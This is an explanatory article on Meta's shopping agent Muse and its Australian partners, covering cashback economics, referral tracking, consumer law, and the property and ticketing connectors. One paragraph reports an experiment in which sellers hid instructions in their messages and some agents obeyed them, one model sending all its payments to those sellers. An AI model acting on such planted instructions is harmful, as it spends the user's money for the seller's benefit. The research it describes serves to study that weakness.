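ShopBack announced its Singapore connector on 28 October, the day Muse opened there. According to FinWave Japan's *ShopBackがMetaのAI「Muse」と接続、シンガポールでキャッシュバック付き買い物支援* (2026), members can connect by choosing ShopBack on Muse's connector screen and signing in, or by typing "Connect ShopBack".

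She can then ask for a flight to Tokyo in December with the cashback included. Muse compares offers from ShopBack's travel partners, including trips through several cities, and shows each price with the cashback taken off. It also gives her a tracking link for the booking.

For ordinary shopping, she can ask Muse whether to buy now or wait. Muse checks which shops on ShopBack stock the product and which pays the most cashback, and it can alert her just before a shop's rate goes up. It also warns her about anything that would cancel the cashback, such as a discount code the shop doesn't allow with it. At restaurants, Muse can show her the vouchers she has, claim new ones and explain how to pay at the counter with ShopBack's payment service.

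ShopBack's announcement says the shopper can either follow the tracking link and make the payment herself, or approve the purchase and let Muse complete it. This is a much more definite promise than any of the Australian retailers has made, but no one has published a test of how often it works.

In Australia, Meta announced ShopBack for price comparison, cashback and rewards on shopping and travel. These features cover much of the Singapore list, so the connector is probably similar, although it may not include the restaurant features.

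ShopBack compares only the shops it works with. It has more than 20,000 online and in-store partners, according to a 2026 press release from Gigs, a mobile data company that works with ShopBack. But a shop that pays no commission won't be among them, even if it has the lowest price, so members may want to ask Muse for both the cheapest option on ShopBack and the cheapest overall.

### How cashback works

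ShopBack explains cashback to new users as a single step, in which they click through to a partner shop and get a little money back, but the process involves several other steps.

The link contains a code that identifies ShopBack and the member's shopping trip. When the shop's page opens, the shop usually saves the code in a cookie, a small file in the member's browser. If the member buys something, the shop's system reads the code and reports the order as a ShopBack referral. The shop generally waits until it is fairly sure the member won't return the goods, then confirms the commission. ShopBack keeps part of it and credits the rest to the member.

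Suppose a shop sells headphones for A$500 and pays ShopBack an 8% commission, or A$40. ShopBack might keep A$10 and give the member A$30, advertised as 6% cashback. A second shop sells the same headphones for A$480 with no cashback.

| | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the checkout | A$500 | A$480 |
| Cashback, paid later | A$30 | None |
| Final cost if the cashback arrives | A$470 | A$480 |
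| Final cost if it doesn't | A$500 | A$480 |

The first shop is A$10 cheaper if the cashback arrives, but A$20 more expensive if it doesn't. It is therefore the better bet only if the chance of getting the cashback is more than two in three.

The gap narrows further if the shop's terms limit cashback to the price before the 10% goods and services tax. The 6% then comes to A$27.27, the final cost is A$472.73, and the chance she needs rises to about 73%. The real chance is probably well above that for a simple purchase from an established shop, but nobody outside the companies knows what it is for a purchase made by an agent.

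This is a good reason to be wary of a price with the cashback already taken off. If she tells Muse to spend no more than A$480, it might offer her the A$500 headphones as a A$470 purchase. She still has to pay A$500 by card today, so Muse should show her that amount when it asks for approval.

The sums are usually much smaller than this. According to the Gigs press release, ShopBack has annual sales of over US$5.5 billion and more than half a million transactions a day, or very roughly US$30 per transaction. 6% of that is US$1.80. Many people wouldn't spend five minutes comparing rates and reading exclusions for US$1.80, so it makes sense to give the job to software if it can do it accurately.

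Confirmed cashback still has to reach the shopper's bank account. In 2024, a user of ShopBack's browser extension complained in a Chrome Web Store review that three withdrawals hadn't arrived after two weeks. One review doesn't show how common such delays are, but it is a reason not to rely on cashback before it arrives.

### Whether the tracking survives

Cookie tracking works only if the same browser opens the link and places the order. An agent can easily break this tracking because it has its own browser.

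The Singapore design should avoid the problem in the simplest case, where Muse gets the member's tracking link, opens it in its own browser and pays in the same browser. The shop receives a referral and then an order, as it would with a human customer.

The tracking is more likely to fail in these cases:

- **The member and Muse share the job.** She opens the link on her phone, then asks Muse to finish the purchase. The cookie is on her phone and the order comes from Meta's cloud.
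- **Muse pays by a different route.** If it opens the link but then checks out through a direct data connection, the order may never pass through the page that holds the cookie. The shop would have to carry the referral code across.
- **Another referral comes last.** Many shops credit only the most recent one. If Muse visits a coupon site on the way to the checkout, that site may get the commission.
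- **The shop takes Muse for a bot.** It might block the order, or accept the order and refuse the commission.

Constantin reports that the Chrome version of Muse works in the user's own copy of Chrome, inside a separate group of tabs. It might therefore share cookies with the user's other tabs, which would help in the first case, but it could also pick up another extension's referral.

The partnerships may conflict with each other. For example, if Kogan offered cashback through ShopBack, a ShopBack member who asked Muse for a television might miss out on it, because Muse could order through Kogan's own connector without using ShopBack's link. A well-designed agent would point this out before the member approves the purchase. Meta hasn't explained which connector takes priority when two partners could handle the same request.

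A cautious member can use Muse to find the best offer, then open the tracking link and make the purchase herself. If she does let Muse buy, she should check soon afterwards that the purchase appears in her ShopBack account. If it's missing, Muse's record of its actions would be useful evidence, because it should show whether Muse opened the link before paying.

### Do agents really ignore hype?

Karl Winther's case for Kogan is that agents compare "specs, features and price, not hype". Experiments from 2025 support about half of that.

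Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and let several leading AI models buy from it. They randomly changed each product's position on the page, price, rating, reviews and labels to find out which of these caused a purchase. The agents generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, as Winther would hope, though price influenced some models far more than others. The agents were also less likely to buy products tagged "sponsored". These results suggest that AI agents would help shops that rely on low prices and hurt those that rely on paid placement.

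But the agents also favoured products with a badge of endorsement from the shop, and all the models preferred products in the top row of the page, although position has no effect on quality. The researchers then had another AI make small changes to product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, and some products gained substantial market share although the products themselves hadn't changed. If hype means wording that sells a product without improving it, agents are open to it, though they may respond to a different kind than people do.

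The Microsoft experiment *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents that represented businesses, with 100 customers and 300 businesses in the main set-up. The customer agents tended to accept the first reasonable proposal instead of waiting for a better one, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Sellers could also manipulate some models by hiding instructions in their messages. GPT-4o sent all its payments to such sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them completely.

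Neither experiment included Muse, and the models are more than a year old, so today's agents may well do better. The Microsoft market also relied on negotiation by message, quite unlike a product catalogue. The results still suggest testing whether Muse also favours fast answers. If it does, a partner with a quick connector could win a sale from a cheaper shop that Muse has to visit page by page.

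In 2020, the Federal Court found that Kogan had misled customers with a 10% discount in a 2018 tax-time sale, because it had raised the prices of more than 600 products just before the sale, mostly by at least 10%. The court later ordered Kogan to pay a A$350,000 penalty. A shopping agent that compared final prices across several shops, rather than relying on the advertised discount, would not have been misled.

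### Is the web too hard for agents?

Justin Lee of ShopBack argued that agents struggle because the web was built for people. There is better evidence for this claim. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) gave agents the same tasks in four simulated online shops, including finding a product, comparing prices and checking out. Some agents had to click through ordinary web pages, while others could search the shops' information in forms better suited to software.

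The agents took an average of 291 seconds per task with ordinary pages, and between 50 and 62 seconds with the other interfaces. So Lee is right that the human web slows agents down, by a factor of roughly five in this test. Accuracy improved much less, from 0.67 to between 0.75 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 means finding every right product and no wrong ones. Even the agents with the better interfaces still made many mistakes.

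Stripe made much the same argument when it announced that Muse could pay with Link. Stripe and Lee's company both have a commercial interest in the argument because they sell products that make it easier for an agent to shop, though the argument could still be right.

Few shops had done much about the problem by the middle of this year. PPC Land cites a May scan by Originality.ai of more than three million websites, which found only 26 with files for the Universal Commerce Protocol, Google's standard for letting agents look up products and check out. Google has since extended the protocol to Australia. Small shops may have trouble catching up. PPC Land quotes a comment from Manil Uppal, who builds commerce tools for agents, that access through Shopify needs approval from Shopify and then from each merchant.

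A formal partnership also lets shops identify the agent. Brent Peterson, who writes about this kind of commerce, pointed out that an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". A shop that can't tell the two apart may block both. An identified connector would let Kogan admit Muse while blocking programs that copy its prices.

Amazon shut Muse out in September, complaining that it had no advance notice that the agent would visit, as James reported in *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience* (2026). The Australian retailers have made the opposite choice, presumably because they expect to gain more from extra customers than they lose when those customers stop browsing their pages. They are likely to lose some impulse purchases, since a person who goes to MECCA for a lipstick may leave with three other things as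 well, while an agent will probably buy only the lipstick.

### What the partners pay, and what they get

Meta and its partners have not disclosed whether they pay each other. The retailers might pay Meta a commission on sales, Meta might have paid them for early access, or each side might just want the publicity. ShopBack has the most obvious way to share income with Meta, because it already earns a commission on each referred purchase, but that isn't evidence that it does.

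Muse has no advertising, and Alexandr Wang's remark to Axios about "commerce opportunities" is still the clearest sign of where other income might come from. A commission on purchases or a fee charged to partners would fit that description.

How Muse ranks shops is just as unclear. Fernandez (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, an AI agent that books, fills forms and buys*, found no way in Meta's September announcement for a business to pay for placement, ask for preference or opt out. Meta also didn't explain there how Muse chooses one merchant over another. The nine Australian partnerships, which came ten weeks later, give businesses at least one formal route into Muse, but Meta hasn't explained whether a partnership improves a shop's ranking.

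Partners could have an advantage even if Meta never changes the ranking. Muse can easily read prices from a connected shop, while a small competitor's site may be slow, confusing or closed to agents. If Muse finds three good televisions at Kogan in the time it takes to load one page elsewhere, it may stop there. The user would have no way to tell whether the television Muse recommended was the best one or just the easiest to find.

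According to PPC Land, Meta's design post says that the first line of Muse's instructions is "Your purpose is to make your user's life better." That line doesn't settle what Muse should do when the user's interests conflict with Meta's, for example over a A$10 difference on a pair of headphones.

Meta has a reason to seek revenue from shopping through Muse. It earned US$59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and fewer people look at ads when an agent does their shopping. Meta has promised to keep Muse's conversations away from its advertising systems, which limits how it can use the data but doesn't rule out commissions or paid ranking inside Muse.

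The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that British advertisers are also unsure how agents from Meta and OpenAI will take in marketing material. Dynamic Business suggests that clear product details and accurate prices will matter more for small Australian retailers, but says this is its own reading and not something Meta or the partners said. The experiments above support this suggestion and show that answering quickly also helps.

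Users can find out whether Muse looked beyond its partners by asking it to list every shop it checked, with the full price and delivery cost at each, though the list won't reveal a hidden commission.

### When Muse buys the wrong thing

In Australia, a purchase through Muse is most likely a contract between the user and the shop. Under the Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract isn't invalid merely because automated systems formed it without a person reviewing each step. Dynamic Business reports that Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase, so a user who approves the wrong washing machine will find it hard to argue that she didn't buy it.

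Whether she can return it depends on who made the mistake. The Australian Consumer Law requires goods to be of acceptable quality and to match their description. If Kogan's listing gave the width as 60 cm and the machine is 65 cm wide, she can ask Kogan for a remedy. If the failure is major, she can choose a refund or a replacement. Kogan can't refuse on the grounds that an agent placed the order.

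If the listing correctly gave 65 cm and Muse misread it, Kogan has done nothing wrong. The law treats this much like a change of mind, for which shops don't have to give refunds. She would depend on Kogan's own returns policy and might have to pay the freight.

Goods also have to be fit for any purpose that the customer has made known to the seller. If a customer tells a shop assistant that she needs a speaker for use in the rain, she has a claim if the one he recommends fails in the rain. If she tells only Muse, and Muse orders the speaker without passing this on, the shop doesn't know her purpose. For an unusual requirement, it would be safer to have Muse ask the shop in writing before it buys.

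The Electronic Transactions Act also lets people withdraw some errors they make when dealing with a shop's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly. The rule covers errors made by a person, so it probably won't help when Muse enters the wrong quantity, especially if the user saw and approved it.

She may have a claim against Meta instead. Companies that supply services to Australian consumers must use due care and skill, and their terms of use can't remove that duty. An error by Muse would not necessarily breach it. She would need to show that Meta failed to use due care and skill and that this caused her loss. Her claim may also depend on whether she pays for Muse, because it is less certain how the duty applies to a free service. No Australian court is known to have ruled on a consumer's claim over a purchase by an agent like this one.

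For small losses, Link's purchase protections would be more practical than a lawsuit. PPC Land found a Link help page with limits of £500 for damage, loss and theft, £250 for free returns, £500 for price drops and £1,000 for a refund guarantee. The page carried a notice that the feature wasn't available in the reader's region.

She also loses the A$30 cashback if she returns the headphones, because the shop cancels the commission. That is fair enough when she gets her A$500 back. If the shop gives her a partial refund for a scratch, she should check that ShopBack hasn't cancelled all of the cashback.

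### What Muse would have to disclose

Australian law bans misleading conduct in business, but it has no general rule that an agent must reveal every commission behind a recommendation. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the ban, has won a case about a ranking that depended partly on payments.

The company was Trivago, a hotel comparison site that had advertised itself as a way to find the cheapest rate. Its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. By Trivago's own data, 66.8% of listings had a cheaper offer available than the one in the top position. The Federal Court found in 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and in 2022 ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties.

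If Muse told users that a Kogan television was the best deal it could find, but had put it first because Kogan paid more, the similarity would be obvious. There is no evidence that Muse does this. A recommendation such as "available from our partner Kogan" would be safer for Meta because it doesn't compare Kogan with other sellers. The same ban could apply to a price shown after cashback. An offer of headphones "for A$470" could mislead a shopper who isn't told that she has to pay A$500 first and will get A$30 back only if the shop confirms the sale.

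Business Quarter reports that consumer protection and financial regulators scrutinised Muse's British launch. In Australia, Treasury reviewed how consumer law applies to AI and concluded in 2025 that the existing law was broadly suitable. The ACCC must therefore apply general rules to agents case by case, and it first needs to find out how an agent's ranking works. With Trivago, anyone could search for a hotel and compare the top offer with the ones below it. Muse gives each user a different answer in a private conversation, so a biased ranking would be much harder to spot from outside.

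## Finding a home with realestate.com.au and Domain

Most Australians who look for a home online use realestate.com.au, and many also use its rival, Domain. Both companies say Muse will find listings for their users, but have promised little beyond search.

Realestate.com.au belongs to REA Group, an Australian company majority-owned by News Corp. Morningstar's company profile, *REA Group Ltd*, puts the site at around four times the size of Domain. CoStar Group, an American property information company, bought Domain in 2025. The deal was worth A$3 billion, according to Macquarie, whose investment bank advised CoStar.

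### What each site promises

Jonathan Swift, REA's product chief, said Muse can find buyers and renters "accurate and up-to-date property listings". Domain's president, Jason Pellegrino, said Muse can find homes that match people's needs and give them "a quick read on suburbs". He didn't mention renting, but Domain lists plenty of rentals, so its connector presumably includes them.

Domain hasn't explained what its suburb summary will contain, and REA hasn't announced anything similar. The summary may well include past prices, because Domain's app already has them. One reviewer on Domain's App Store page found the historical data difficult to navigate but very helpful for researching a suburb, a street or a single address. An AI agent would be well suited to searching that data.

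A quick summary of a suburb's rents can also be misleading. Suppose houses typically rent for $850 a week and two-bedroom flats for $560, and Muse reports a median of $700 for the whole suburb. Someone looking for a flat might rule the suburb out unnecessarily. It helps to ask Muse which kinds of home a figure covers and how old it is.

### The ChatGPT app

The best guide to REA's connector is an app it launched inside ChatGPT on 11 February 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *REA launches Australia's first ChatGPT property search app*). According to REA's description, carried by the trade publication Elite Agent, users can ask in ordinary language for homes for sale anywhere in Australia. One of REA's sample requests is for three-bedroom townhouses with a garage near Richmond, in Melbourne, for less than $1.5 million.

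The results appear on a map, each with a preview showing up to seven photos, the description, any price information and the selling agent's details. Users can filter by budget, bedrooms, bathrooms and features, and sort by price, newest or relevance. Watson (2026) notes in *realestate.com.au launches ChatGPT app for homebuyers* that users can also change one requirement without starting again. The app then guides them to contact the agent, save the home or open the full listing on realestate.com.au.

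Seven photos can interest a buyer but are often too few to judge a house by, which suits REA because it wants people to click through. REA also owns 20% of the company behind the American site Realtor.com, which launched its own ChatGPT app in March that works in a similar way. According to the announcement, *Search Homes and See What You Can Afford* (2026), the app helps people with early decisions about budget and location, then sends them to Realtor.com to schedule a tour or talk to an expert.

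Domain doesn't appear to have released an equivalent app for ChatGPT or any other assistant before Muse. But its owner, CoStar Group, launched an AI search product in June for Apartments.com, its American rental site.

The table compares the ChatGPT app with the announcements for Muse. "Announced" means an executive promised it at the launch. No one has published a test of either property connector.

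| Function | REA's ChatGPT app | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Find homes for sale | Yes | Announced by REA; implied by Domain |
| Find rentals | No | Announced by REA; likely for Domain |
| Filter by budget and bedrooms | Yes | Likely, but not announced |
| Map and photos | Yes, up to seven photos | Not announced |
| Summarise a suburb | Not listed | Announced by Domain |
| Link to the listing and agent | Yes | Likely, but not announced |
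| Book an inspection | Not listed | Not announced |
| Apply for a rental | No | Not announced |
| Make an offer | Not listed | Not announced |

The biggest difference is in rentals, where REA promises more for Muse than its ChatGPT app offered in February, so renters couldn't learn much about Muse from that app's record.

### One rental search through both sites

Suppose a nurse in Melbourne types, "Find me a two-bedroom flat within half an hour of the Royal Melbourne Hospital by tram or train, for up to $650 a week. I have a cat." The example assumes both connectors cover rentals, and its numbers are invented.

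The bedrooms and the rent are easy to turn into search filters. The commute is harder, because people have traditionally searched property sites by suburb. Muse might choose likely suburbs first and then check the trip from each address. Requests like hers are common. Mitchell (2026), in *realestate.com.au launches AI property search suite*, reports that 32% of AI searches on realestate.com.au include a commute or travel radius, and 18% give an exact travel time.

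Filtering for homes that allow a cat is even harder, because some listings welcome pets and a few discourage them, but many don't mention them. If Muse keeps only the flats that mention pets, it will exclude homes whose landlords might have agreed. It should keep the listings that don't mention pets and mark them "ask about the cat".

Suppose realestate.com.au returns 14 flats and Domain returns 11, with eight on both sites. Muse would then have found 17 different flats (14 + 11 − 8), six of them only on realestate.com.au and three only on Domain. Someone who normally checks only realestate.com.au would see three more flats.

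To get from 25 results to 17 homes, Muse has to recognise the duplicates. "2/14 Station Street" and "Unit 2, 14 Station St" are easy to match. If a listing leaves out the street number, Muse would have to compare the photos, the rent and the agency. It should do this cautiously, because two flats in the same block can have the same agency, the same rent and the same picture of the front door. Merging two different flats would hide a home from her, which is worse than listing one flat twice.

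Some homes that seem to be on only one site may be on both. For example, an agent might cut a flat's rent from $660 to $640, and realestate.com.au might show the new rent while Domain still shows the old one. Domain's search would leave the flat out because $660 is over her limit, so Muse would find it only on realestate.com.au. She would still see the flat, but if both sites showed the old rent, she would miss a home she can afford. A search up to $680, with the flats listed above her limit in a separate list, would catch it.

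When the sites disagree about a home, Muse should show both versions and let the user ask the real estate agent. Agreement between the sites is not strong evidence that a detail is correct, because agencies commonly enter a listing once in their own software, which sends it to both. If someone types "2 bathrooms" for a flat with one, both sites will probably have the same mistake.

Missing prices are mainly a problem for buyers. Victoria requires landlords to advertise a fixed rent, so the nurse should rarely see a flat without one. Listings for homes for sale often show only "Contact agent" or "Auction". The agent may still have given the site a price for its search filters, so a home can turn up in a search for less than $1.5 million without showing a price. Muse could leave these homes out, but then a buyer might miss the best one. It could estimate the price, but buyers may mistake the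 estimate for the seller's figure unless Muse labels it clearly. The safest option is for Muse to list homes with no published price separately and offer to write to the agents.

Outdated listings hurt renters most. The national rental vacancy rate was 1.5% in June, according to an REA Group investor presentation (2026). In a market that tight, a good flat can go in days, but its listing may stay up until the agency removes it. Even a live connection to the site shows only what the agency last posted. Muse could add further delay if it relied on saved results, so if the nurse asks on Thursday about a flat that Muse found on Monday, it should look up the listing again before answering.

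Swift's "accurate and up-to-date" describes REA's listings, not how Muse handles them. Neither Meta nor the two sites have explained how Muse will deal with duplicates, conflicting prices or homes that are no longer available, or which site's link she will get when a home is on both. That matters to the sites because it could decide which of them gets credit for her enquiry.

Muse can't find a home that neither site lists. Some landlords advertise only with a sign in the window, on a smaller website or in a Facebook group, and agents sometimes approach buyers they already have on file before advertising a home. When the ChatGPT app came out, Swift said realestate.com.au has "more homes for sale than anywhere else". The site could have the most listings and still miss some homes, and the claim doesn't cover rentals. It would help the nurse to ask Muse where it looked, and to take "no flats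 available" to mean that these two sites list none today.

### Inspections, applications and offers

Both companies' own apps already help with some of the later steps. Domain's app shows users upcoming inspection times for the homes they have shortlisted, lets them choose which to attend and gives them directions. Realestate.com.au's app has a "make an offer" button, according to Elite Agent's *Five fresh features*. REA's AI Assistant, a chat tool on its own site and apps, can also take a user from a question towards an enquiry or inspection in one conversation, Mitchell reports. Neither company has promised to bring these features to Muse.

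Muse might be able to do some of this without them. With the nurse's approval, it could email a real estate agent from her Gmail account to ask for an inspection, then put the time in her Google Calendar. Its browser might also be able to fill in an enquiry form on the site. These are general abilities of Muse, however, and the property sites' operators could block the browser if they disliked the results.

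Mistakes quickly become more serious after the search. If Muse books the wrong inspection, somebody wastes a Saturday morning. A rental application usually includes identity documents, payslips and the names of referees, so sending one to the wrong agency or a fake landlord exposes all of that information. The nurse may also not want her manager to get reference calls about five flats she has never seen.

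Even a casual offer shows the seller's agent what the buyer is prepared to pay, though it generally doesn't bind anyone until both sides sign a contract. If Muse offers $820,000 for a house when the seller would have accepted $790,000, and then withdraws the offer, the agent will still know the buyer was prepared to pay $820,000.

Automatic applications would probably help renters more than automatic searches, because the forms are tedious and the first good applicant may get the flat. But if thousands of renters have agents that apply for every suitable flat, property managers will have to sort through far more applications from people who are only mildly interested. That may be one reason for the sites to start with search.

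### Why both rivals would join

In April, REA began advertising that realestate.com.au attracts the buyer for nine in ten homes that sell after being listed on the site. Domain sued, calling the claim misleading, and REA has also accused Domain of misleading the market. Lauer (2026), in *Judge orders REA to disclose documents*, reports that REA has to hand over its communications with Deloitte, the accounting firm it says validated the claim. She dates the legal battle to May, whereas Online Marketplaces' *REA Group Ends FY26 With Flat Listings and Double Digit Yield Growth* (2026) dates Domain's Federal Court claim to July.

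Realestate.com.au and Domain compete for audience because agents, developers and home sellers pay to advertise to it, while buyers and renters use the sites for free. REA Group (2026) reported that its residential revenue rose 12% to A$1.29 billion in the year to June. The number of homes listed for sale was flat, but the company earned 13% more per listing. Sellers accept paying more as long as they believe realestate.com.au has the buyers.

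An average of 12.7 million people visited realestate.com.au each month that year, and 6.3 million of them didn't visit Domain. The site received 146.4 million visits a month, 104.5 million more than Domain.

REA wants its listings to appear in AI assistants in case some of those people start their search there. Swift gave this reason for the ChatGPT app. *REA unlocks personalised property searches with ChatGPT app* (Lauer, 2026) quotes him as saying that younger property seekers were taking up AI tools faster, and that REA hoped to reach them early and then keep them engaged on its own platform.

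Domain arguably has more to gain from Muse. About half of realestate.com.au's visitors don't look at Domain in a typical month, so they miss homes listed only there. A Muse search that covers both sites would show them Domain's listings. REA's great advantage is that people open its site first out of habit, and that habit matters less when an agent can easily check both sites.

Competition may also give both companies good reason to supply Muse, even if both would prefer that everyone still came directly to their websites. If REA had stayed out, Muse users would have found their homes through Domain, and vice versa. Neither company has given this as its reason, but it fits their situation.

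### The case against the bargain

REA sounded wary of AI partnerships a year ago. Woodruff (2025), in *AI & Competitor Anxiety Dominate REA Sentiment*, reports that its managers promised analysts to approach them with "thoughtfulness and consideration" and stressed the need to protect REA's intellectual property and the value of its data. REA was in ChatGPT three months after those remarks and in Muse a year after them.

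Sceptics' first worry is that people will get their answers from the assistant and not visit the property site. According to *AI Fears Overwhelm REA's Operational Resilience* (Peel, 2026), REA's managers said in February that AI accounted for less than 1% of its traffic and that the share had recently fallen. At 146.4 million visits a month, 1% is about 1.5 million. The investment bank UBS took the low share as a sign that people still go straight to the site. That's reasonable, but the figure presumably counts people who arrived from an AI service. It can't count people who got their answer there and never visited, which is the loss REA should fear. The figure also predates the ChatGPT app by a few days.

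Visits matter to REA because a seller who buys its flagship Premiere+ listing is paying for prominence on a page that people scroll through. If Muse reads all the results and picks the three that best fit the nurse's budget and commute, a bigger advertisement may achieve nothing. REA could have the connector return premium listings first, but then Muse's users would have reason to doubt that they were seeing the best homes. Neither REA nor Meta has explained what the connector does.

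Customer data is the second worry. REA's August presentation included a slide that contrasted "what everyone else sees" with what REA sees, including the homes people search for, save, inspect and enquire about. Conversations add a great deal to that data. Mitchell reports that 59% of AI searches on realestate.com.au begin with a lifestyle or a commute instead of a suburb, that 40% ask about a home's style or condition, and that 72% of users refine their request at least once. When the nurse tells Muse about her shifts, budget and cat, Meta's system handles that conversation, and REA may receive only a request for two-bedroom flats under $650.

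REA clearly wants people to have these conversations on its own site. It finished rolling out AI Assistant to all its members in August, according to *REA bets on AI assistance to bolster property search* (Crotty, 2026). REA told investors in a slide that 21% of the assistant's sessions led to a "high-value action". It's hard to know whether 21% is good, because the figure covers only seven weeks, the slide doesn't define the action, and there is no comparison with ordinary searches.

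Financial analysts have been divided over the risk AI poses to REA, though they were judging AI in general, months before Muse existed. In November 2025, Macquarie cut its valuation of REA by 15% to allow for uncertainty about AI and Domain. The broker Jarden considered REA the best protected of the online classifieds companies it covers, but still lowered its target price in February from A$196 to A$177, citing uncertainty about how fast AI would improve. Bell Potter saw some exposure in search, but argued that REA's real value lies in decades of property and buyer data, which a rival can't easily copy. Most of the brokers in Peel's survey recommended buying the shares.

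Bell Potter's argument is stronger for REA as a whole than for the Muse connector. The history may be hard to copy, but a connector gives Muse today's list of flats, which is the part renters need most. A lot depends on the terms of the companies' agreement, which they haven't published. REA could limit how many listings Muse can fetch, forbid Meta to store them and require a link back.

REA's visits have fallen recently, but Muse can't be the cause because it didn't open in Australia until November. The Bull's *REA Group Shares Add Double Digits To Reclaim A$180* (2026) gives an average of 137.4 million visits a month for July to September 2026. Reuters' *REA Group reports record audience growth in Q1* (2025) gives 147.9 million for the same months a year earlier, a drop of about 7%. REA's lead over its nearest competitor shrank from 111.4 million to 97.5 million, which implies that Domain's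 visits rose from 36.5 million to 39.9 million. A weaker property market, with new listings in Sydney and Melbourne down 16%, is a more likely explanation, along with Domain's gains.

Domain's own figures are more favourable to it. Online Marketplaces reports Pellegrino's claim that Domain had a record 7.7 million visitors in June, and that the number of people who used only Domain had grown 65.5% while REA's equivalent fell 14.2%. REA's own figures are also consistent with a decline in its exclusive audience, which was 6.7 million in the September quarter of 2025 but averaged 6.3 million over the full year to June.

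Muse could make these contests harder to judge. REA's audience figures come from Ipsos iris, which measures people aged 14 and over on computers, phones and tablets. A search that Muse runs from Meta's cloud probably won't count as a visit by the nurse, even if she ends up renting the flat. REA's nine-in-ten claim has a similar weakness, because it relies on matching people's activity on its sites to later sales. If Muse finds a buyer a house that is listed on both sites, REA and Domain could also argue in court over which site should get credit for the sale.

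Real estate agents may not mind who wins that argument if Muse sends them serious customers. One person who can afford a flat, likes the commute and has already asked about pets is worth more to a property manager than a hundred who scroll past it, so enquiries are a better test of the bargain than visits. Realestate.com.au averaged 2.5 million buyer enquiries a month in the year to June, up 8%, but Quartr's *REA Group (REA) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary, reports that they were lower in the September quarter. REA hasn't reported how many enquiries come from its ChatGPT app, and its next results, due in February, will be the first to cover any weeks with Muse.

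## Fitness with SWEAT and event tickets with Ticketek

SWEAT and Ticketek are Meta's only local partners in fitness and entertainment. Neither has explained how its connector works. Ticketek's published rules for buyers are detailed and give a good idea of what an agent will have to handle, but little is known about SWEAT's connector.

### What Muse might do in SWEAT

SWEAT is an Australian fitness app, aimed mainly at women, that the trainer Kayla Itsines co-founded in Adelaide. Subscribers follow programs that set each week's workouts and demonstrate the exercises. For the Australian launch, Muse is meant to help users pursue their fitness goals through the app, which could mean anything from recommending a program to managing a user's whole training week.

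Neither Meta nor SWEAT has said whether Muse can read a member's program, schedule her workouts or record her progress. Meta's American launch post included an adjusted training plan as an example of the agent's general abilities, not of a connection to SWEAT.

Muse can do some of the scheduling without connecting to SWEAT. If a member tells it that she trains on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, it can block out 45 minutes in her Google Calendar on those days. If she then has to fly to Sydney from Monday to Wednesday, Muse could move the sessions to Thursday, Friday and Saturday, but that would remove the rest days between them, which may be there for a reason. Unless Muse can also change the schedule in SWEAT, the app will still list her first session on Monday.

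Recording progress requires even more access, and errors can go unnoticed. If Muse records a workout as completed because it was in the calendar, her training history will include sessions she skipped. It would be better for Muse to ask her whether she did the workout.

Neither company has said whether she needs a SWEAT subscription. She probably does, since SWEAT makes its money from subscriptions and has not announced free workouts for Muse users. Someone who doesn't want to pay can ask Muse to write a training plan, as most chatbots will. This is awkward for SWEAT, because the agent that brings it customers can also imitate part of what it sells. The filmed demonstrations and the trainers' own programs are harder to replace, so SWEAT may prefer a connector that sends people to its app over one that gives the workouts to Muse.

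### Exercise data

Meta and SWEAT have not disclosed what data they will exchange. A connector that only recommends programs could work with a member's goal, experience and available equipment. One that adjusts a program would also need a record of the workouts she has finished, and perhaps the weights she lifted. Neither function obviously requires her body weight or progress photos.

SWEAT has offered post-pregnancy programs, so colleagues who share her calendar could learn from an entry with the program's full title that she has recently had a baby. She might also tell Muse about a sore knee so that it picks different exercises. Both companies would generally need consent to collect such health information, as with the dinner guests' dietary restrictions.

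The permissions she sees when she connects SWEAT should be the first real evidence of what the connector does, including whether it can change her workouts or only view them. She should also find out whether disconnecting SWEAT deletes what Muse has already learned from it, because Muse has its own memory.

### Ticketek and Ticketmaster

*Global Ticketing & Live Event Technology Firm AXS Flexes Its Muscle* (Eliezer, 2026) reports that the ticket company AXS is trying to challenge Ticketek and Ticketmaster, the "Big Two" of Australian ticketing. Ticketek generally doesn't run the events it sells tickets for. Under its terms of sale, it acts as a legal agent for the venue or promoter. In a purchase through Muse, the AI agent would act for the buyer and Ticketek would act for the venue or promoter.

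Muse's two ticketing connectors overlap less than its two property connectors. A venue usually gives one company the right to sell most of its tickets, so searching with both connectors will find more events but rarely a lower price for the same seat. Muse could also miss events with tickets sold by AXS or a smaller company, unless it looks for them in its browser.

Ticketmaster connected to Muse ten weeks before Ticketek did. Schwenger (2026), in *Ticketmaster wird erster Musikpartner für Metas KI-Agenten*, identifies it as Muse's first music partner, and Houghton (2026), in *Live Music Industry News Roundup*, mentioned the link two days after the American launch. The discovery and comparison that Meta promises here match what Ticketmaster has done with other assistants. Ticketmaster says its connection to Anthropic's Claude retrieves event information and ticket availability inside the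 chat. Interspace Music's *Ticketmaster Launches on Google Gemini for AI-Powered Event Discovery* describes a Gemini version that also compares seats and prices. The fan then completes the purchase on Ticketmaster's platform, with the seats already selected.

The promised Ticketek booking might mean that Muse pays for the tickets, or that it links to a checkout page, as in Gemini. Ticketek's existing chatbot, Stella, doesn't indicate which, since the jobs Ticketek lists for it are finding event information, answering questions and pointing customers to pages on the site. Ticketek's help page *When do tickets go on sale?* lists only its website, app and ticket agencies as official places to buy. The page doesn't mention Muse, though Muse could still buy through the website.

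### Buying seats for a popular concert

An agent should have little trouble booking a Tuesday comedy show with plenty of seats left, but a stadium concert is much harder because the tickets may sell out within minutes. The example below uses Ticketek's rules with invented prices and times.

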